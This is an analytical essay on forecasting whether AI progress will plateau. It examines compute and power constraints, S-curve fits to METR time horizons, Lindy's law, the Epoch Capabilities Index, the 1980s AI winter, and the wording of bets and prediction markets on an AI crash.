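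*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around the time natural text runs out. If reasoning training also fails to create general new abilities, scaling comparable to that of the roughly six years after ChatGPT could take another 20 to 25 years. Nobody can check this yet, but the compute forecast is specific enough to bet on.

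The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Its computing capacity equals that of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit. Epoch's 2030 run would need nearly 20 million, more than the roughly 15 million bought worldwide by the time of Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, one site would reach 20 million early in 2029. However, Meta's Hyperion is due to have only 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months.

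Larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a laboratory can rent up to $30 million of chips almost at once, but a data centre or power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years. Power may be the hardest part. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an extrapolation by Epoch AI in which the leading machine of June 2030 costs $200 billion and draws 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. Local opposition could delay such projects further. Constantin's *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (2026) reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

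Money has also become tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, so growth would depend on investors' confidence, which can disappear quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still expects growth to continue to 2030, but lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

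The third Stanford AI100 report, published on 10 November 2026, was more pessimistic about scaling. AI100 asks a panel of experts to assess AI every five years. According to Constantin, the 12 panellists credit scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but think it is now short of new high-quality data and that computing for the leading models costs too much. They expect further progress to come mainly from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

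The panel's worry about cost is consistent with the cash-flow figures, and its worry about data is consistent with Epoch's 2026–2032 window. But laboratories had already been giving models more time to reason for two years, so the part about reasoning time describes the present more than it predicts. The account also gives no date or threshold. Days earlier, Epoch AI had reported that training compute was still growing fivefold a year, though this is an average since 2020 and could hide a recent slowdown. The panel did not think AI itself had stalled, since Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* summarises the report as finding a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance".

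### When a company chooses to slow down

AI developers can also slow down on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

A six-week delay is too short to count as a plateau. At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises by about 20% in six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

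A much longer halt, whether by law or by agreement between companies, could decide a bet. Suppose Ann can bet $100 against Ben's $300 that AI will plateau. She thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will meet a technical limit before the deadline and, independently, a 10% chance that governments will ban large training runs for long enough to flatten the scores. If either cause counts, her chance of winning is 28% (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), above the 25% she needs to break even. If only a technical limit counts, her chance is 20%, and she should refuse the bet.

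Ann and Ben could exclude deliberate halts, but then a judge would have to decide why a company slowed down. A company short of chips or money has an incentive to describe a delay as caution, and it may really be delaying for both reasons. It is probably simpler to settle the main bet on the scores, whatever the cause, and bet separately on whether a government or a leading company will stop training for, say, six months.

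The terms should also cover models that a company has trained but not released. Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. If other companies did the same, the best public score could stay flat for a year while unreleased models kept improving, then jump when the companies released them.

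## Fitting an S-curve to the length of tasks AI can do

Forecasters who don't know which input will run short can still look for a slowdown in the results, for example by fitting an S-curve to past progress and seeing where it flattens. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did this with a widely discussed chart of the length of tasks AI can do. They found that the curve had begun to bend in June 2025. Within two weeks, the chart's publisher added a model whose result was far above the curve's maximum.

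### How METR measures a time horizon

The chart comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

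METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a second and more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages their successful times. If it has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

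p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human needs. METR estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. A larger β means p falls more sharply as tasks get longer.

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance for a 12-hour task and a 30% chance for a 48-hour task. The longest task it can complete 80% of the time takes a human about 70 minutes.

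These percentages are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. From 2019 to 2025 the best horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.6-fold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used a larger set of tasks and found faster recent growth. The horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023. For those released since 2024, it doubled every 89 days, or grew about 17-fold a year.

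### One S-curve, then two

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one S-curve to the growth over time in METR's horizons for 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, each among the best when it came out. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, more than five months before the last of these models was released. METR had considered an S-curve in its original paper and placed the inflection point far in the future.

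They also proposed a reason for the shape. In their account, companies first improved base models by adding data and computing power, and these gains levelled off. Training models to reason then started a new period of rapid growth. Their second model multiplies the two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The "base" and "reasoning" terms are both S-curves in time, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve.

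Multiplying the curves lets overall progress look exponential while individual technologies level off. The growth rates of two multiplied quantities roughly add, so a fast-improving new technology can make up for an old one that has stalled. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product keeps growing until the last inflection point, and after that it is always at least a quarter of its ceiling.

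The plateau in this model is partly an assumption. Because the model includes only two technologies, the horizon has to level off once both have matured, and the data only help to set the date. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave AI experts to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely. The aircraft speed record went through several changes of technology before it stopped rising.

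They wrote that their aim was to show how fragile the existing forecasts of exponential growth were, not to establish a rigorous forecast, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. The version for the machine learning conference ICML has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract includes the same caveat.

### Why the fit errors don't settle it

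The single S-curve fitted the 15 horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential. METR gives horizons in minutes, so these correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

| Curve | Average squared error | What the fit minimised |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | Squared error in the horizon |
| Product of two S-curves | 204 | Misfit to results on individual tasks |
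| METR's exponential | 340 | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon |
| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | 512 | Misfit to results on individual tasks |
| Product of two exponentials | 2,875 | Misfit to results on individual tasks |

Ge and colleagues measured all of these errors in-sample, on the same models they had used to fit each curve. A curve with more adjustable numbers usually scores better on such a test, whether or not it can predict anything. The single S-curve has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two.

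Ge and colleagues also measured error differently from METR. They chose the S-curve that minimised the squared error in minutes, then compared all the curves on that measure. METR had minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 20% miss on a five-minute horizon the same weight as a 20% miss on a three-hour one. In minutes, those misses are 1 and 36, which square to 1 and 1,296, so the newest models, with their longer horizons, dominate the comparison.

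An S-curve with an inflection point on 6 June 2025 that passes close to METR's figures for 2025 puts GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at a few seconds, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes. The S-curve's estimate is too low by a factor of roughly a hundred, but this error counts no more in the fit than missing a three-hour horizon by five minutes.

The errors in the table do not seem comparable. The product of two exponentials has an error eight times larger than METR's simple exponential, even though it becomes that simple exponential when γ₂ is close to zero. If both fits had minimised the same error, the more flexible curve could hardly have done worse. Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair for this reason.

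The low error of 27 also depends on where the data stop. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last of the 15 models, came out on 19 November 2025 with a horizon of 173 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later, and in December METR put its horizon at 289 minutes. A smooth curve barely changes in five days, so it would miss at least one of the two by about 58 minutes or more. If Ge and colleagues had added Opus 4.5, those two models alone would have raised the average squared error to at least 420 for any smooth curve, S-shaped or exponential.

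### What early data can reveal about a ceiling

A logistic S-curve over time has the formula

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. At t₀ the exponent is zero, so h is exactly K/2. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula is almost the same as K × e^(r(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth.

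Doubling the ceiling, K, and moving the inflection point, t₀, later by one doubling time leaves the early part of the curve unchanged. With a seven-month doubling time, a ceiling 1,000 times higher delays the inflection point by about ten doublings, or just under six years. Early data therefore fit a ceiling of ten hours as well as one of 10,000 hours.

An S-curve separates slowly from the exponential it starts on. It is 10% below the exponential when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, and 50% below at the inflection point. METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and the gap doesn't become that large until the inflection point. An analyst with a series of models could probably detect the bend somewhat earlier, because the models are tested on the same tasks and their estimates share many of the same errors. METR rejects the S-curve fit because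 it sees no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

The inflection point also depends on the scale. An S-curve's percentage growth rate is r(1 − h/K), which falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point. On a logarithmic scale, the curve therefore bends downwards everywhere and has no inflection point. The curve stops steepening on 6 June 2025 only when h is plotted in minutes, and the percentage growth rate falls both before and after that date.

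A bettor would do better to use the horizon's doubling time, which should lengthen if the horizon is following a single S-curve. As of January 2026, METR estimated shorter doubling times for recent models than for older ones.

### The ceiling implied by the single curve

The curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, 6 June 2025, so the ceiling can be estimated from models released around then. OpenAI's o3 came out in April with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4 came out in July with 109. The curve should have been at about 103 minutes on 6 June, so its ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

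Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of 289 minutes was already above that ceiling when the paper appeared, although its uncertainty interval, 110 to 1,268 minutes, extended well below it. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours, as Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reported. The lower bound of that interval was also well above the ceiling.

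In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the success curves too shallow and so inflated the newest horizons. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then tried other reasonable methods, most of which lowered the estimate further.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| First published | 14.5 hours | 4.3 |
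| After the correction | 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 2.2 |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7.2 hours | 2.1 |
| Both of these changes | 5.3 hours | 1.6 |

The comparison is still slightly unfair to Ge and colleagues, because they used METR's older set of tasks. The newer set gives longer horizons for recent models, raising o3's by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% brings it to about 5.3 hours, the same as the lowest estimate in the table. The single curve therefore fits the evidence only if every doubtful choice is made in its favour, so its ceiling was almost certainly wrong.

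METR's original trend was also too low. A horizon that doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the newer tasks would have reached 6.8 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, but METR's corrected estimate is 12 hours. The trend's error was much smaller, though, and the interval around METR's estimate includes 6.8 hours.

None of this refutes the model with two S-curves. Ge and colleagues report that its forecasts are similar to those of METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flatten only after that. Results from before that date therefore can't show which model is right.

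### Scott Alexander's reply and Lindy's law

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander ranked the paper first in the mock hall of fame, ahead of the solar projections. He agreed that every exponential eventually flattens, but argued that this doesn't make one likely to flatten just when somebody analyses it. He thought people who forecast a plateau should either explain what drives progress and why it will stop, or treat AI as a black box and use a neutral default.

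Alexander's default is Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He compares it to passing a geyser with a sign saying that it last erupted ten minutes ago. Someone who knows nothing else about the geyser should expect another eruption fairly soon. If the sign said 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be a remarkable coincidence.

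The law follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the life of the trend. The fraction of that life that has already passed, f, is then equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A trend that has run for seven years will end within two more if its total length is less than nine years, so f must be greater than 7/9, which has a probability of 2/9, or 22%. In general, the chance that a trend will end within the next b years is b/(a + b), where a is the number of years it has already lasted. This chance reaches 50% when b equals a.

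Under this formula, the median is seven more years, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. If Alexander's "on average" meant the ordinary average, the formula would be a steeper Pareto distribution, and the chance of the trend ending within two years would be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. He admitted that he didn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution even means in the case of AI.

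The start date matters even more. Alexander counts from 2019, which he says people choose somewhat arbitrarily as the start of the scaling era. Counting from the first reasoning models in September 2024 makes the trend a little over two years old in December 2026 and gives a 47% chance that it ends within two more years, compared with 3% if the count starts at the founding of AI research in 1956.

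Today is also probably not a random moment in the trend's life. People ask when a trend will end once it has become dramatic enough to notice, which is more likely to happen late in its life. If they asked only in the second half of its life, f would lie between 0.5 and 1, and the chance that the trend ends within two years would double to 44%.

Another problem is that Lindy's law estimates when a trend will change, and a trend can change by speeding up, as METR's trend did in 2024. If 22% is the chance of any change, the chance of a plateau must be lower.

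So 22% is a reasonable starting point, but equally defensible assumptions give 3% to 47%. Ann, who needs a 25% chance of a plateau to break even against Ben, could justify taking or refusing the bet. Facts about chips, electricity and money should count for more than the age of the trend, as Alexander accepts. He offers the law to people who don't trust any model of AI progress.

He is also somewhat unfair to the paper. Ge and colleagues do give a reason for the slowdown, arguing that reasoning is a single technology that will mature. The explanation is thin, but it makes their second model more than a curve fitted to data points. They also object, fairly, that the other side's exponential growth has to stop at some point and the curve doesn't show when.

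### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, so in principle METR's chart can't saturate the way an ordinary benchmark does, but METR still needs tasks that the best models fail.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. None of the tasks takes a human more than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

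The horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, that length depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data. METR found that giving Opus 4.6 a perfect record on every task under 15 minutes would have lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

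A few tasks can also change the estimate a lot. Leaving out the published tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Most of that drop came from a handful of machine learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and METR thought the high scores seemed legitimate.

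A saturated task set can hide a plateau or imitate one. Because METR's estimates of task length are noisy, the tasks it rates as longest are likely to be ones it has overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models, so a true slowdown could look like continued growth. If METR instead stopped publishing horizon estimates above 16 hours, its chart would end in a flat line however fast the models improved.

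The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complained that the uncertainty intervals were too wide to separate models that plainly differed in ability, and called for many more long tasks. LawrenceC, a METR employee, replied that Opus 4.6's horizon was too long for the current tasks to measure accurately. He said the intervals exaggerate the uncertainty about differences between models because they mostly reflect the choice of tasks. METR and Epoch AI had built a set of longer programming tasks called MirrorCode, but models seemed to have partly saturated it before it was finished.

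These problems affect bets on time horizons. Someone who bet in January 2026 that a model would reach 12 hours by the end of February would have won on the figure METR published on 20 February, but the March correction lowered the estimate to 11 hours and 59 minutes. The terms of a bet should specify the set of tasks, the date of the estimate, and what happens if METR declines to give one.

The forecast from the two S-curves is now very hard to check against METR's chart. It diverges from exponential growth only after July 2026, and by then the best models were probably near or above the 16-hour limit.

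### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index that keeps adding harder tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, can avoid saturation. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

The index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. This is consistent with exponential growth in time horizons, because the index behaves more like the logarithm of the horizon than like the horizon itself. METR measured a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, so one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 3.4 points (14 × 89/365).

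Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to early data and checked their predictions against later models, a kind of test that Ge and colleagues lacked. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. Progress had sped up on the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines did best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. That supports Ge and colleagues' view that reasoning was a separate source of growth.

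But most of the eight curves could only rise at a steady or increasing rate, so the study was better suited to finding an acceleration than a plateau. Progress was steady on a fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also noted that the three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Progress in other areas may have been slower.

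Record scores stalled in the summer of 2026, which briefly looked like the start of a plateau, but then rose again. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and no model in Epoch AI's data from the next two months beat it. By mid-August the record was two points below the trend line. Lee then reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 166. In November, *The Epoch Brief* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174.

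Epoch AI had fitted its trend to models released up to June. Extending the line to 12 November gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the very top of that range. Part of the jump may come from revisions to the index, since GPT-6 Astra's score had risen to 169 by November. Fable 5.2 would still be above the line if three points were subtracted to account for this.

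This gives a rough test of the two S-curves. Each can at most double after its inflection point, so under the model the horizon can double fewer than two more times in total after 6 June 2026. The limit is probably little more than one doubling, because the base curve had passed its inflection point 18 months earlier. Between June and November the top score on the index rose by 11.5 points, or 8.5 after the same adjustment. At 3.4 points per doubling, that is 2.5 to 3.4 doublings in five months.

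The conversion is crude, because the index covers more than software tasks and each score is uncertain by about three points either way. Still, progress after the predicted inflection point was faster than the trend, although the model implied it would slow down. Anyone who had bet on the June 2026 date using this index would be losing.

However, the index measures performance on benchmarks, which may rise faster than usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for employees. But those results are from a single month, so they can't show whether performance at such work is levelling off or still improving.

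## Bets and markets on an AI crash

Many people who expect trouble for AI think investors and customers will stop paying for it, and they say little about test scores. AI researchers discussed such a crash in 1984, and much of it happened within a few years.

### The AI winter of the 1980s

AI was a booming business in 1984. Companies sold expert systems, which apply if–then rules taken from human specialists, and Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the programming language most AI researchers used. A panel at that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence discussed whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript.

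Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case for 1989, five years ahead. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its autonomous vehicles did not work, and Japan's government would abandon its "fifth generation" computer project. Every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything AI-related. McDermott said some people called this an "AI Winter".

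Unlike most warnings, this scenario had a date and several events that anyone could check. But McDermott added that he didn't think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. Big companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had barely studied the subject, and he expected these groups to disappoint. He thought company presidents would then complain to senior defence officials about the millions they had wasted. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected a shakeout fairly soon among the makers of AI computers and expert systems, but thought the government would keep up its funding and probably increase it. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support, and thought they would become better informed instead.

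The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could now run the same software for less. Lisp Machines, Inc. went bankrupt that year, although its larger rival Symbolics survived until 1996. Many companies found expert systems too costly to maintain, and DARPA cut its spending on AI sharply in the late 1980s. Japan continued its Fifth Generation project until 1992 but missed its most ambitious goals.

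By 1989 the milder version had happened, but not all of the worst case. Ohlander was right about the companies but wrong about the funding, which his own agency cut. Schank's explanation fits expert systems better than Lisp machines, whose makers failed largely because other computers improved so quickly. None of the speakers gave a probability for a winter, so it is impossible to tell how well they judged its likelihood.

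### The bet between Ellen and Abramovitch

In spring 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who wants to restrict AI companies, offered to bet on an AI crash in a post on a forum for effective altruists. He would receive $25,000 if a crash came and pay $3,125 if it did not. Those are odds of 1 to 8, so he would break even if the probability of a crash were 11.1%. He described them as 1 to 7, which would make the break-even probability 12.5%.

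Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, negotiated a larger stake from Ellen. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, set Ellen's $5,000 against Abramovitch's $25,000. Ellen wins if at least two of these three things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
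- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Ellen's break-even probability is 5,000/30,000, or 16.7%. Each man's expected gain depends on whose estimate one uses.

| Bettor | Chance of a crash, in his own view | His expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen, when he made the bet | 25% | +$2,500 |
| Ellen, 11 days later | 12.5% | −$1,250 |
| Abramovitch | 4% | +$3,800 |

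Ellen lowered his estimate because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. He kept to the bet, which he regarded as a hedge. If he won, he planned to give the money to someone who would organise communities against the weakened AI companies, so a dollar would be worth more to him after a crash. With a 12.5% chance of winning, he would break even if a dollar were worth 1.4 times as much to him then (0.875 × 5,000 / (0.125 × 25,000) = 1.4).

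The criteria matched Ellen's forecast poorly. They required revenue to fall by at least half, but he expected a crash by 2029, most plausibly in investment, and thought subscription revenue might mostly hold up. When a reader asked about this, Ellen explained that he had first suggested measuring investment, for example by the number of venture-capital deals. Abramovitch wanted to avoid measures that interest rates, tariffs or the wider stock market could move. They also considered Anthropic's valuation, but Ellen worried that the company would refuse to sell shares at a lower price until it had no choice, much as homeowners refuse to sell in a slump. The two settled on revenue because both could check it, even though it measured the crash Ellen expected only indirectly.

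The thresholds now look very low. Polymarket's page for *AI bubble burst by...?* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at roughly $13 billion, eight times its threshold. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 83 times its threshold for a whole year. Nvidia's data-centre business took in more than $100 billion in one quarter of 2026, over 11 times its threshold.

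The bet was effectively over by about February 2026. A company's revenue for the year only grows as the months pass, so a later collapse can't bring it back below a threshold it has already passed. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was taking in about $20 billion a year and Anthropic about $9 billion, so both passed their 2026 thresholds within roughly a month. From then on, Ellen could win only one of the three criteria, so he would have lost his bet on a crash by the end of 2026 even if every AI company had failed in March. Abramovitch asked him for payment well before the deadline.

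Comparing each quarter's revenue with the previous peak would have avoided this problem. But revenue would still be an incomplete measure, because a company can sell more and more while running out of money. Anthropic's finances show how much the choice of figure matters:

- Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that growth was slowing.
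- It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.
- Its net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, the figure in the headline of Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. But $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment that resulted from the company's rising valuation.

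A bet that Anthropic would lose more than $50 billion in six months would have won because investors thought the company was worth more. Rijo also reports that Anthropic has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing, which is probably the most worrying number. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

### Polymarket's contract on a bursting bubble

Polymarket opened its contract on 19 November 2025. By August 2026, traders had traded about $2.9 million on the contract and two versions with earlier deadlines. The contract resolves to "yes" only if at least three of six events occur, most of which could also happen for reasons unrelated to a crash.

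| Event | Another way it could happen |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's shares close 50% below their record | Interest rates rise and all technology shares fall |
| SOXX, a fund that holds chip companies' shares, closes 40% below its record | The same |
| OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy | A lawsuit or fraud ruins one company |
| Another company acquires OpenAI | A buyer pays a high price for a thriving business |
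| The rental price of an H100, an older Nvidia chip, stays at $1.00 or less for five days | Newer chips are so much better that few people want the old one |
| TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro closes 50% below its record | One of the five has problems of its own |

Three of the six events concern share prices and would tend to happen together. A slump that halved Nvidia's share price would probably also cut the fund's by 40% and halve that of at least one of the five suppliers. So the contract could pay "yes" without any AI company failing, and its price is mostly a forecast about chip shares. When trading began, Super Micro had already lost more than half its value since its peak in March 2024, so on a literal reading one of the three events needed for a "yes" had already happened.

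The other two share-price conditions still require a very large fall. As of August, Nvidia's record was $236.54, set on 14 May 2026, according to Polymarket's *NVIDIA (NVDA) all-time high by ___?* (2026). Half of that is about $118, but the exact threshold is slightly lower because the record is an intraday high and the contract uses closing prices.

The timing rule is ambiguous. The three events must occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which might mean within a single 90-day period or within 90 days of the deadline, 31 December 2026. If all three had happened in May and share prices had recovered by August, the market would resolve to "yes" under the first reading but "no" under the second. If traders disputed the outcome, holders of the UMA cryptocurrency could end up deciding which reading applies, as they decided the argument over Zelensky's suit.

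The earlier deadlines, 31 December 2025 and 31 March 2026, passed without the bubble bursting. A page on the trading site Accrue, apparently from the spring of 2026, shows the contracts for those dates at 0% and the contract for the end of 2026 at 22.5%. The end-of-2026 contract had fallen to 12% by 23 August. By 10 October it was down to 6%, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026).

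Most of the drop from 12% to 6% could be due to the shorter time remaining, without traders having become more confident in AI. The market had 130 days left in August and 82 in October. If a burst is equally likely on each remaining day, that alone would lower a 12% chance to about 8%. The other two percentage points need another explanation, part of which may be that traders demand a smaller discount when their money is locked up for less time.

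Technology shares then fell. The Nasdaq 100 stood at about 30,900 on the October page and about 27,800 in mid-November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket gives Bitcoin a 62% chance of falling below $60,000 by year-end* (2026). That 10% fall in five weeks is far short of what the contract requires.

### How the wording changes the probability

Ellen's own estimates show how much the wording matters. Before he had precise criteria, he guessed a 40% chance of a crash in 2025 and said he would lower the figure once a few measures were chosen to decide the question. Given three revenue thresholds, he lowered it to 25% and then 12.5%. The bet also allowed an extra year for a crash, which should have raised his estimate. His general view of the industry had hardly changed, but the bet counted a crash only if customers left.

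Metaculus has a question on an AI "bust or winter", with criteria that Ellen considered much stricter than his own idea of a crash. He saw that the forecasters' consensus was far below the 12.5% implied by his first offer, and wondered whether he should have asked for better odds. The forecasters could have shared all his concerns about AI companies' losses and still given a low probability, because a bad year for investors wouldn't be enough to meet the question's criteria.

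In an earlier Metaculus question, *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, Anthony (2018) asked forecasters to predict the index's value at the end of 2021 rather than answer yes or no. The combined forecast from 79 forecasters was −0.632, and the result was −0.5. An index can register a mild downturn that a yes-or-no question would miss, but few people outside Metaculus would know what a score of −0.5 means.

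Some definitions of a crash are much looser. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), a question proposed in March 2025, defined a burst as a fall of 30% or more in relevant shares, without specifying a starting point or how long the fall had to last. In early April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, Nvidia's shares closed 37% below their January record. Measured from that peak, the fall met the definition of a burst within a month of the question's appearance, although the shares set a new record in June.

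Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* guards against this by requiring a lasting fall. Either at least three major AI companies must stay 30% or more below their peaks for three months, or there must be a documented drop in venture funding for AI. Three major financial news outlets must also describe the decline as a burst or crash and attribute it mainly to AI. In April 2026 traders put the chance at 39%.

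The next table applies four of these definitions to three invented events, all of them in the second half of 2026.

| Event | RAND proposal | Manifold | Polymarket | Ellen's bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares fall by 35% for four months over doubts about AI, then recover | Yes | Probably yes | No | No |
| Rising interest rates halve Nvidia and Broadcom, and the chip fund loses 45% | Yes | No | Yes | No |
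| Anthropic and OpenAI lose 95% of their customers, but chip shares fall by only 25% | Unclear | Probably yes, if funding also falls | No | No |

Most people would call the last event a crash, but it would lose both of the bets with real money behind them.

The deadline matters as well as the definition. Manifold's 39% covered about 20 months, while Polymarket's 6% covered 82 days. If the risk is the same every day, a 39% chance over 20 months is equivalent to about 6% over 82 days, so traders on the two sites may have seen almost the same daily risk. But Polymarket's rules require a much deeper fall, so one would expect its price to be lower. It could be higher than expected because some traders like long shots, or because sentiment changed between April and October.

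A still higher estimate appeared in November, from economists at Cambridge and London Business School who used a language model to score hundreds of thousands of articles about financial markets from 170 years of *The Economist*. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the economists' method gave a 97% probability that AI was in a bubble in September 2026, compared with 94% for the period before the dot-com crash. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that 97% was the top of a range of estimates.

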